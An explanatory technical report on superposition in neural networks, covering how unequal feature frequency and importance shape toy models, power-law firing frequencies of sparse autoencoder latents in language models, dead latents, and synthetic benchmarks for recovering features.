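# Unequal Feature Frequency and Importance in Superposition Theory

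## What do feature frequency and importance mean, and why do theories often make them equal?

Superposition is the storing of more features in a neural network layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog's ear. A layer's state on one input is a list of m numbers, called its activations, where m is the layer's width. Researchers turned to superposition to explain why many single neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to work out what a network has computed. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one.

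A feature's frequency is how often it appears, and its importance is how much an error on it matters. The two are easy to confuse. Much of the theory assumes that all features are equally frequent and equally important, but real features almost certainly differ in both respects.

### Features as directions, and what overlap costs

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, gives the standard account. In this account, each feature is a direction in the m-dimensional space of activations. If feature i has the vector $W_i$ and the value $x_i$ on some input (zero when the feature is inactive), the layer's activations are the sum of $x_i W_i$ over all features. A later layer reads feature i back by taking the dot product of the activations with $W_i$.

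The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis. Word embeddings support it, since the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) challenges it with examples of quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. The theories of unequal features mostly treat each feature as a single direction.

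Only m directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, but the number that fit grows exponentially with m if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees. Because these directions overlap, every other active feature j adds an error of $x_j (W_i \cdot W_j)$ to a readout along $W_i$. This error is called interference.

Sharing a dimension causes little error when features are rarely active, as a two-feature example from Shi and colleagues shows. Each feature is 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. A layer with one dimension stores feature 1 in the positive direction and feature 2 in the negative direction, so it holds their difference. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then reads out each feature. The readout is exact unless both features are active. In that case they cancel, both are read as zero, and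 each contributes a squared error of 1. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 from dropping a feature, and sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. The ReLU is essential, because the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

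### The standard toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a small network in which all of this is visible, and most later theory uses it or a close variant. The input x has n entries, one per feature, with n larger than m. It stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Feature i is active with probability $p_i$, its frequency, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. (The original notation uses the sparsity $S_i = 1 - p_i$.) The network squeezes x into m dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

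$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions $W_i$, and the same matrix serves for storing and for reading. The bias b has two uses. For a feature that the network does not store, it can supply the feature's average value as a guess; for a stored feature, a slightly negative bias wipes out small amounts of interference, at the cost of shrinking the true signal. Training adjusts W and b to lower the average of a weighted squared error:

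$$L = \sum_i I_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature i. Storing more than m features can help a network with the ReLU, but never one without it.

After training, the length of $W_i$ shows whether the network represents feature i: close to 1 if it does, close to 0 if it does not. A finer measure is the capacity share, the fraction of one dimension that a feature has to itself:

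$$C_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Elhage and colleagues called this quantity dimensionality, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) called it capacity. The shares of all features add up to at most m. A feature with a share of 1 is dedicated (no other feature overlaps it), one with a share of 0 is dropped, and one with a share in between is shared. Each feature in the two-feature example above has a share of 1/2.

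*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) distinguishes weak superposition in whole layers, where the network represents about m features and ignores the rest, from strong superposition, where it represents nearly all n features with overlaps. The sum of all the $p_i$ is the active count E, the expected number of active features on a single input.

The model is greatly simplified because it stores features without computing with them and receives the list of true features as its input. Nobody has such a list for a real language model.

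### Frequency and importance enter the loss differently

A feature's frequency is how often it is active in the data. Its importance depends on the task and measures how much an error of a fixed size hurts performance when it occurs. Suppose a language model trains on mostly English web text. A feature for whether a document uses curly or straight quotation marks might be active on half of all inputs, but an error in it would affect only the prediction of the next quotation mark. A feature for Welsh text might be active on one input in 2,000, but an error in it would harm the prediction of nearly every word that follows.

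Put rough numbers on the two, with frequency 0.5 and importance 0.01 for the quotation marks, and frequency 0.0005 and importance 10 for Welsh. If the toy network drops a feature and outputs zero for it, the expected loss is

$$p_i \, I_i \, \langle v^2 \rangle$$

where the last factor is the average squared value of the feature when active (1/3 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1). The product of frequency and importance is 0.005 in both cases, so dropping either costs the same. If dropping were the only option, a theory could safely merge the two quantities into one.

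Frequency and importance have different effects when features overlap. When feature j is active alone, its interference with feature i adds an expected loss proportional to $p_j \, I_i \, (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$, before the ReLU removes any of it. Here $p_j$ is the frequency of the feature that causes the error, and $I_i$ is the importance of the feature in which the error occurs. The quotation-mark feature would interfere with overlapping features a thousand times as often as the Welsh feature would, but an error of the same size would add a thousand times as much to the loss if it occurred in the Welsh feature.

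The two-feature example gives the same lesson exactly. Let the features have frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and importances $I_1$ and $I_2$, and suppose feature 1 is the one worth keeping if one must go. Dropping feature 2 costs $I_2 p_2$. Sharing the dimension costs $(I_1 + I_2) p_1 p_2$. Sharing is therefore better when

$$p_1 < \frac{I_2}{I_1 + I_2}$$

and the frequency of feature 2 has cancelled out. In this fixed arrangement, what decides whether feature 2 gets a place is its importance and how often feature 1 is active. A trained network can also adjust the lengths of its vectors and its biases, so this is an illustration and no general rule.

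Papers differ in whether they separate frequency from importance. Scherlis and colleagues describe how much a feature matters to the loss as "a mixture of importance and sparsity". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, keep data statistics and importance separate, and find that training speed without superposition depends on both. Liu and colleagues use no separate importance weights in their loss and treat a feature's frequency rank as its importance rank.

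*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction but starts from quanta rather than directions. Quanta are indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge that a model has either learned or not. Each quantum has a frequency of use and an amount by which it reduces the loss per use. The main derivation assumes that this reduction is the same for all quanta and lets only the frequency vary.

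### What equality buys

The original toy model allowed each feature to have its own frequency and importance, but Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all features the same frequency and varied importance, for instance by making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. For their study of geometry, they made importance equal too. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, keep importance equal throughout, but start with equal frequencies and then let them vary.

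The most obvious benefit of treating features as equal is that there are fewer numbers to specify. A model with n features has n frequencies and n importances. If all features share one frequency and one importance, only the frequency has to be specified, because multiplying every importance by the same constant rescales the loss without changing the best solution.

Equal frequency and importance also make the geometry regular. If the network represents a fixed number of features with vectors of length 1 and no bias, the benefit of representing them is constant, so the network only has to minimise interference. This is like spreading points apart on a sphere, and is closely related to the Thomson problem in physics, which concerns how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. When the points are equal, the best arrangements tend to be symmetric, such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.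 Liu and colleagues note that equal angles are no longer optimal when frequencies differ, since a frequent feature may benefit from smaller overlaps.

The largest gain is a formula for the loss. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, studied the toy model with many identical features, where swapping the labels of any two leaves the problem unchanged. Large trained networks turned out to have the same symmetry in a statistical sense. In one network with 512 features, each active on 4.5% of inputs, every feature's weight onto its own output was about 1.29 and every bias about −0.18. The interference on any output is a sum of many small terms, so it behaves like Gaussian noise, and only its size matters. The whole matrix then reduces to three numbers: the weight of a feature on itself, the bias, and the typical size of the interference. The loss per feature becomes

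$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{off}} + p\,L_{\text{on}}$$

with one term for an inactive feature and one for an active feature, and both are integrals over a single noise variable. With unequal features, each output needs its own three numbers, and they all depend on one another through W.

Although they used this simplification, Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in real networks to be non-uniform and said they were far from a full theory of that case. They listed how to estimate real frequency and importance curves among their open questions.

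Equal frequencies remain a common default. Some recent tests of sparse autoencoders use synthetic data with known features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. Researchers hope that these dictionary units, called latents, correspond to features. The default data in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) give every feature the same frequency, with an average of 60 features active per input, and unequal frequencies are included as a variation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses unequal frequencies by default, on the grounds that the frequencies of concepts in natural data follow power laws. This choice affects the tests because very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction error.

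### Power laws and Zipf's law

The unequal frequencies in these studies nearly always follow a power law. Number the features from most to least frequent. Then

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

where α is the frequency exponent. Doubling the rank divides the frequency by 2^α anywhere on the list, so a plot of frequency against rank with logarithmic axes is a straight line of slope −α. At α = 0 all features are equal, and a larger α means a more skewed distribution.

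Zipf's law is the case where α is near 1, as found for words. The second most common word in a long text appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. The law is only approximate even for words. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to 31,075 English texts. The best version passed a standard goodness-of-fit test on about 40% of the texts, and another passed on only 15%. In large collections the line also bends, and *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* gives a slope steeper than 2 for very rare words. Whether features inside a network follow the same pattern is a separate empirical question.

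A worked example gives a feel for the exponent. Take one million features and count a firing each time a feature is active on an input. The shares of all firings are then:

| Share of all firings | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent feature | 0.0001% | 6.9% | 19% |
| Most frequent thousand | 0.1% | 52% | 82% |
| Most frequent tenth | 10% | 84% | 96.5% |
| Rarest half | 50% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

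At α = 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is about 12.09 after 100,000 terms and 14.39 after a million. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the 100,000 most common features, about 84%, which leaves 16% for the rarest 900,000. Raising α to 1.2 cuts that 16% to 3.5%.

Suppose ten of the million features are active on an average input. With equal frequencies, each feature is active on one in 100,000 inputs. At α = 1, the most common feature is active on about 70% of inputs and the least common on one in 1.4 million. The formula can also give probabilities above 1. For the most common feature, this happens at α = 1 when the average number of active features exceeds 14.4, and at α = 1.2 when it exceeds 5.3. *Beyond SAEs* therefore caps every frequency in its data at 1, while *SynthSAEBench* rescales the whole curve to lie between a chosen minimum and maximum.

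### Converting the exponents

Different papers use α for different quantities. From here on, α is always the exponent in $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and the sources' notation converts to it as follows.

| Source | Form in the source | α in the convention used here |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues; *SynthSAEBench* | $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ | unchanged |
| Guo and colleagues | $p_i \propto i^{-\epsilon_p}$ | equal to $\epsilon_p$ |
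| *Beyond SAEs* | $p_i \propto r_i^{-\beta}$, with $r_i$ the rank | equal to β |
| Michaud and colleagues | $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ | their α plus 1 |
| Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues, second form | number of words with frequency n $\propto n^{-\beta}$ | 1/(β − 1) |

The last row counts how many words share a given frequency instead of ranking them, so a Zipf exponent of 1 appears there as β = 2. The quanta convention is the easiest to misread because its α is one less than the exponent used here. Michaud and colleagues set α to 0.4 in a test on artificial data, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.4. Among a million items, the most frequent tenth would account for about 25% of uses at an exponent of 0.4 and 99.5% at 1.4.

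## How unevenly do features fire in trained language models?

Measured firing frequencies in trained language models span several orders of magnitude and fall off roughly as a power law. The fitted exponents range from about 0.6 to 1.2, and the rarest frequencies drop faster than the fits predict. These measurements are of sparse autoencoder latents, which may or may not correspond to the model's features, whose frequencies are required for a theory of superposition.

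### From activations to a frequency curve

At each token (a word or piece of a word, in its context), a sparse autoencoder takes the layer's activations x, computes a value for each latent and rebuilds x from those values:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_0 + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here latent i reads the activations along the direction $e_i$ and adds to the reconstruction along the direction $d_i$. Training lowers the squared error between x and its reconstruction while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero, either by penalizing active latents or by applying a hard rule. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero.

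A latent fires on a token when $f_i$ is above zero. Its frequency is the share of tokens in a sample on which it fires. Researchers plot frequency against rank on logarithmic axes and estimate α from the slope. In a TopK autoencoder the frequencies add up to k, which the researcher chooses, so the active count E does not measure a property of the model.

### Curves from language models

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how unequal latents are because they wanted autoencoders that still work after losing most of them. They trained three TopK autoencoders on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The dictionaries had 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, with k set to 64, 128 and 256, so the average latent in each fired on one token in 256. On 100,000 unseen tokens, the central part of each frequency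 curve followed an approximate power law with an exponent between 1.00 and 1.20, and the larger dictionaries had slightly shallower curves. In the tail, frequencies fell more sharply than a power law.

The fits had an R² between 0.868 and 0.887, which supports a power law less strongly than such high values suggest. Sorted frequencies can only fall as rank increases, so many distributions lie fairly close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Frequencies drawn from a log-normal distribution, which is not a power law, would give an R² of about 0.82 on a fit over all ranks, however wide their spread.

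The sample of 100,000 tokens is also small for this purpose. A latent with a true frequency of 10⁻⁵ fires once on average in a sample that size, and has a 37% chance of not firing at all. At 10⁻⁶, that chance is 90%. Even at 10⁻⁴, with ten expected firings, the estimated frequency is typically off by about a third.

Counting noise probably does not explain the whole drop in the tail. If an exponent between 1.0 and 1.2 held all the way down the list, with no frequency above 1 and the total still equal to k, the rarest latent in each dictionary would fire about 20 to 45 times in the sample. That is enough to keep the curve close to its line if firings are independent, but many come in clumps. The Welsh feature from the earlier example is active on one input in 2,000, but those inputs are concentrated in Welsh documents. If the 100,000 tokens came as about 200 passages of 512 tokens, roughly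 nine samples in ten would contain no Welsh.

Other autoencoders give different slopes. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) plots curves for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was 0.74 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.57 for one of about 32,000.

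Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a Zipf curve with an offset, $p_i \propto 1/(i + c)^{\alpha}$, to how often latents fire in public TopK autoencoders. For activations of the size found in GPT-2 small, α was about 1.0 and c about 6.8. The offset flattens the top of the curve, so the most frequent latent fires about 2.2 times as often as the tenth, compared with ten times under a pure Zipf law. The fit had an R² of 0.982 overall and 0.996 between ranks 100 and 20,000. Past rank 20,000, latents again fired less often than the curve predicts.

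| Source | Autoencoders | Exponent α | Rare end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter and Søgaard | TopK, Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 to 65,536 latents | 1.00 to 1.20 | falls faster than the fit |
| Michaud, Gorton and McGrath | Gemma Scope, about 16,000 and 32,000 latents | 0.74 and 0.57 | outside the fitted range |
| Ayonrinde | TopK, GPT-2 small size | about 1.0, with an offset | falls short past rank 20,000 |

Among a million features, the rarest half would account for about 26% of all firings at an exponent of 0.57 but under 1% at 1.20. Some of the difference between these exponents may come from the choice of layer or of the ranks to fit. Training length may matter too, since Peter and Søgaard used 50 million tokens and Gemma Scope used billions. But both Gemma studies found shallower curves for wider dictionaries, which suggests that the exponent depends partly on the dictionary and not only on the model.

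Search models show a similar pattern. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and match them by similarity. For one retriever, they counted how often each latent appeared across the documents of MS MARCO, a standard search collection. The counts were approximately Zipfian, but they declined less steeply than word counts do, and a group of latents at the top appeared nearly everywhere.

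Clavié and colleagues also used the unequal frequencies for search, by applying BM25 to latents instead of words. BM25 is a classical search formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. On a suite of 15 search tasks, the latent version scored 0.526, compared with 0.521 for the retriever's own similarity score and 0.419 for BM25 on words. A latent's frequency was therefore a useful guide to how much it narrowed a search. This result is for retrievers, though, and the same method scored only 0.245 on BERT, a language model without retrieval training.

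### Forcing latents to fire equally

Ayonrinde also tested the inequality more directly, using a Feature Choice autoencoder. Each latent in this autoencoder gets a quota of tokens in a batch and fires on the tokens that match it best. The quotas can be equal or follow the fitted Zipf curve. Ayonrinde compared the two by replacing a layer's activations in GPT-2 small with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much of the model's predictive performance remained. The Zipf quotas did better than the equal ones by more than 10% on this measure, called loss recovered.

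An autoencoder forced to use its latents equally therefore describes the activations worse. This is good evidence against equal frequencies, but not for Zipf's law in particular, because the comparison included only one unequal alternative. The method also fine-tunes an autoencoder that was first trained without quotas. If its latents already fired unequally, an equal quota would have damaged what they had learned.

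### How a dictionary divides its latents

A frequency curve would describe the model directly if every feature had exactly one latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath worked out when this should fail. In their model, an autoencoder has N latents to distribute and gives $n_i$ of them to feature i. $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature i when it is present, including the cost of firing latents. The best allocation minimises

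$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

They write the loss as this sum by assuming that each latent serves one feature and that different features have orthogonal directions. Superposition breaks the second assumption, as they acknowledge, so the model is best read as an account of competition between common and rare features.

In the simplest case, each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent captures such a feature completely, so the best dictionary of N latents has one for each of the N most frequent features and none for the rest. If α is above 1, the loss from the missing features falls as $N^{-(\alpha-1)}$. At α = 1.2, doubling the dictionary would cut that part of the loss by only 13%.

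An autoencoder can use many latents to represent a single feature that has several dimensions. For example, a few latents can roughly reconstruct a quantity that moves around a circle, such as the time of day, and adding more lets each one cover a shorter arc. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained small autoencoders on points on a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered it. An autoencoder may therefore reduce its loss more by adding another latent to a common circular feature than by giving a rare feature its first latent.

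Suppose every feature's loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. At the best allocation, moving one latent from any feature to any other gives no gain, so $p_i n_i^{-\beta-1}$ has to be the same for all of them. This gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\alpha/(1+\beta)}$$

If α is below 1 + β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If α is above 1 + β, this number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/\alpha}$, because the most common features take up a fixed fraction of the dictionary however large it becomes. At α = 1.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would cover only about five times as many features.

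A single common feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with α = 1.5, the most frequent feature had a slowly falling loss curve, and every other feature needed one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all of the other 97 million latents went to the most frequent feature.

Whether real autoencoders behave this way depends on both exponents. For points spread over the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and the loss was still improving at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Real features vary in strength in this way, so Michaud, Gorton and McGrath regard this as probably the strongest argument against the harmful case. They also found that few latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary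 pointed in almost the same direction as another latent, whereas many would if they were covering one small shape.

The frequency exponent, α, is harder to determine. If β is 0.05, the harmful case requires α above 1.05, and Peter and Søgaard's range of 1.00 to 1.20 includes values on both sides of that threshold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat the Gemma Scope slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 as estimates of their own exponent, which is α − 1, but under their formula the slope equals α itself. Both slopes are well below 1.05, so they are evidence against the harmful case, provided that latents correspond one to one with features.

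That condition may well not hold. An autoencoder can learn several latents for one feature, or a latent for a combination of features. It can also show absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A latent for dogs might not fire on golden retrievers because another latent already covers them, so the measured frequency of "dog" would be too low. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave the question open because the true frequencies and shapes of real features are unknown. Token frequencies in a model's output layer and the sizes of gradient clusters can be used to estimate an exponent without autoencoders, but they measure different things.

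### Which concepts get a latent

Researchers can also start with concepts of known frequency and check which ones have a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its middle layer, and on average fewer than 300 latents fired per token.

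The researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). For each concept, they gave the model a prompt that named it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in data similar to the autoencoder's training text.

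Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or never did not. The chance of finding a latent rose with the logarithm of the concept's frequency along an S-shaped curve. It passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a test sample). For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, the threshold was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

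The rule is what we would expect if each feature gets one latent and Zipf's law holds. If N latents go to the N most frequent features, the rarest feature with a latent has a frequency proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so a threshold proportional to 1/N implies α near 1. The number of live latents grew about 11-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, which would lower the threshold about 11-fold if α were 1 and about 18-fold if α were 1.2. The curves coincide only roughly, so they may not rule out the larger exponent.

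In larger dictionaries, some of the extra latents represented finer distinctions among common concepts, and others covered rarer concepts. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. A frequency curve mixes these two effects.

A latent's firing rate can also differ greatly from the frequency of the concept it is named after. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of this latent's firings are unrelated to the bridge. A rough calculation suggests that the problem is general. If 300 latents fire on each token and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest of 12 million latents fires about once in 600,000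 tokens, which is about twenty times as often as a concept at the threshold is mentioned. Some of the extra firings may be legitimate, since a text can discuss a concept for many tokens without naming it.

A model can represent a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Several broader latents can also identify a concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. Because the model and the autoencoder were trained on very similar text, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the model's training data from the effect of its frequency in the autoencoder's.

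### Dead latents

Dead latents, which never fire on a large sample, are the extreme case of the steep drop at the end of the frequency curves. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

If latent frequencies followed Zipf's law, rarity alone would not explain why these latents don't fire in 10 million tokens. With 300 latents firing per token, even the rarest of 34 million would fire about six times in that many tokens. Either the frequencies of the rarest real features fall much faster than Zipf's law predicts, or training leaves these latents unused.

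Ayonrinde attributes the shortfall past rank 20,000 to training. A latent that rarely fires receives few updates, so it improves slowly, becomes less useful than competing latents and fires even less, until it stops firing and is counted as dead. The share of dead latents depends heavily on the training method, which supports this explanation. Ayonrinde cites a dictionary of 16 million latents that was 90% dead without countermeasures and 7% dead with a training term that uses dead latents to account for part of the remaining error. The model was the same in both cases, so much of the missing tail came from the dictionary.

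Feature Choice autoencoders have no dead latents because their quotas make every latent fire in every batch. Ayonrinde's batches held 1,536 tokens, or more when several were combined, so such a latent cannot represent something that appears once in a million tokens. The absence of dead latents therefore does not show that these autoencoders have learned the rare features.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains why rare features are slow to learn even without competition. A feature's direction improves only on inputs where the feature is active, so the average update is proportional to the feature's frequency. If the frequencies of K features follow a power law with exponent α, plain gradient descent takes at least $K^{\alpha}$ times as long to remove a given fraction of the error in the slowest direction as in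 the fastest. For 16,384 features, this bound is 128 at α = 0.5 and 16,384 at α = 1. Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients, lowers the bound to $K^{\alpha/2}$ under simplifying assumptions. Vafaii and colleagues propose an update rule that divides out the frequency, which makes all directions converge equally fast in an idealised case.

### Recovery when the true features are known

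Synthetic data removes the main uncertainty because the researcher sets the features and their frequencies. The autoencoder receives only the activations, and the researcher can then check its latents against the true features and frequencies.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Three explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them when feature frequencies were constant. When frequencies varied, all four captured only the most frequent features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the rare features.

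O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, separated two tasks that an autoencoder does at once, learning the feature directions and working out which features are active on an input. They used 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time, and scored each method by the average correlation between true features and their best-matching latents. When a method had to do both tasks, it scored 0.7 to 0.8 with equal frequencies and 0.5 to 0.6 under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. When they supplied the true directions, the best score was higher under Zipf's law (about 0.85) than with equal frequencies (about 0.75). The same was true when they supplied the true feature values for training, with best scores of about 0.8 under Zipf's law and 0.6 with equal frequencies.

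Unequal frequencies made the directions harder to learn without making active features harder to detect. This fits the account of slow learning from rare examples. But the experiment was tiny, and its frequent features were also larger, so frequency alone may not explain the whole effect.

The larger benchmark *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations between features and a hierarchy in which specific features appear only alongside general ones. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because dictionaries for real models probably also have too few. *SynthSAEBench* measures how well each latent detects its closest true feature with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained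 on the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features, but the autoencoders did not extract all of it.

This benchmark still lacks very rare features. Its frequencies follow an exponent of 0.5 and range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, so even the rarest feature is active on one input in 2,000. The threshold concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary were thousands of times rarer, so doing well on this benchmark does not show that a method can find features like those.

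Vafaii and colleagues used the same data with 16,384 latents, one for every feature, so a shortage of latents could not explain why rare features were missing. They scored detection of the rarest quarter of features separately. Their method, which combines the frequency-corrected update with a repeated search for the active features on each input, detected these rare features better than every standard autoencoder they tested. Some rare features are therefore missing because of the learning method, and better methods can recover some of them without any change to the underlying features.

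### What a frequency curve leaves out

Even a perfect frequency curve would not show how important each feature is. Dropping feature $i$ adds $p_i I_i \langle v^2 \rangle$ to the loss, and the curve gives only $p_i$.

Peter and Søgaard's pruning experiment shows that a latent's frequency does not fully predict its importance, even for reconstruction. They ranked the latents of a trained autoencoder and measured how well the top-ranked ones alone could reconstruct the activations. Ranking by mean squared activation, which corresponds to $p_i \langle v^2 \rangle$, gave better reconstructions than ranking by frequency at every dictionary size. The curve for mean squared activation also roughly followed a power law in its middle range, with exponents from 1.03 to 1.27, and again fell faster in the tail.

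Mean squared activation still leaves out the importance $I_i$, because reconstruction error weights all directions in activation space equally, while the model's predictions depend on some directions more than others. Peter and Søgaard found a correlation of about 0.8 between reconstruction error and the effect on the language model's loss, so the two usually agree, but not always.

The latents that activate most strongly can differ from those that most affect a model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and looked for the latents behind the answer "sad". They switched latents off one at a time and found that the two with the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When they ranked latents by average activation instead, the latent for wanting to be alone came first,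 after some that respond to the start of any text, but the next was one that fires on the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". Measuring importance requires interventions like these on enough text to include cases where rare features are active.

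## How does a small network share its dimensions among unequal features?

If all features are active most of the time, a small ReLU network gives each of its most important features a dimension and drops the rest. As all the features become rarer together, the network starts to store features in pairs, beginning with the least important of those it keeps. Eventually even the most important feature shares a dimension. These results come from experiments that varied importance but gave every feature the same frequency. Making one feature rarer than the others may or may not have the same effect as lowering its importance, depending on how crowded the network is.

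### Networks with unequal importance

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on five features of decreasing importance, with two dimensions to store them. All five had the same frequency p. When they were always active (p = 1), the network stored the two most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At p = 0.2, it stored the four most important features as two antipodal pairs, in which one feature's vector is the negative of the other's, and dropped the fifth. At p = 0.1, it stored all five, with their vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

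An antipodal pair, as in the earlier two-feature example, produces errors only when both features are active. In a pentagon, neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, so even a feature that is active alone raises each neighbour's readout by about 0.31 times the active feature's value. Negative biases can remove part of this error.

A larger network had 20 features, five dimensions and importances $I_i = 0.7^i$, which makes the last feature about a thousandth as important as the first. At p = 1, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension, as a network without a ReLU does at any frequency. As p fell, antipodal pairs appeared among the less important stored features, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At very low p, every stored feature overlapped with others, and the network moved from pairs to tighter arrangements. Elhage and colleagues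 found essentially the same pattern with 80 features, 20 dimensions and $I_i = 0.9^i$.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) reused the set-up with 20 features and five dimensions for 100 networks, varying p from 0.999 to 0.001. They counted "effective features" with an entropy formula that gives less weight to weakly represented features. The count ranged from about one feature per dimension to about four, which is all 20 features.

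Even the most important features can share dimensions. In an independent replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a network with 32 features, eight dimensions, $I_i = 0.9^i$ and p = 0.05. The network kept the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten, whose vectors shrank almost to zero. The cutoff was about a tenth of the top feature's importance. The top feature's vector was almost exactly opposite to the sixth's, and the second feature's vector was opposite to the ninth's.

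A sparse autoencoder that Bal trained on the same activations had one latent for the line shared by the first and sixth features. The latent fired every time the first feature was active and never when the sixth was, because a latent can respond to only one end of a line. The sixth feature's direction nevertheless matched the latent's almost perfectly, with an absolute cosine of 0.9998. The same thing happened with the second and ninth features. A count of latent firings would therefore have missed two stored features, the less important one in each pair.

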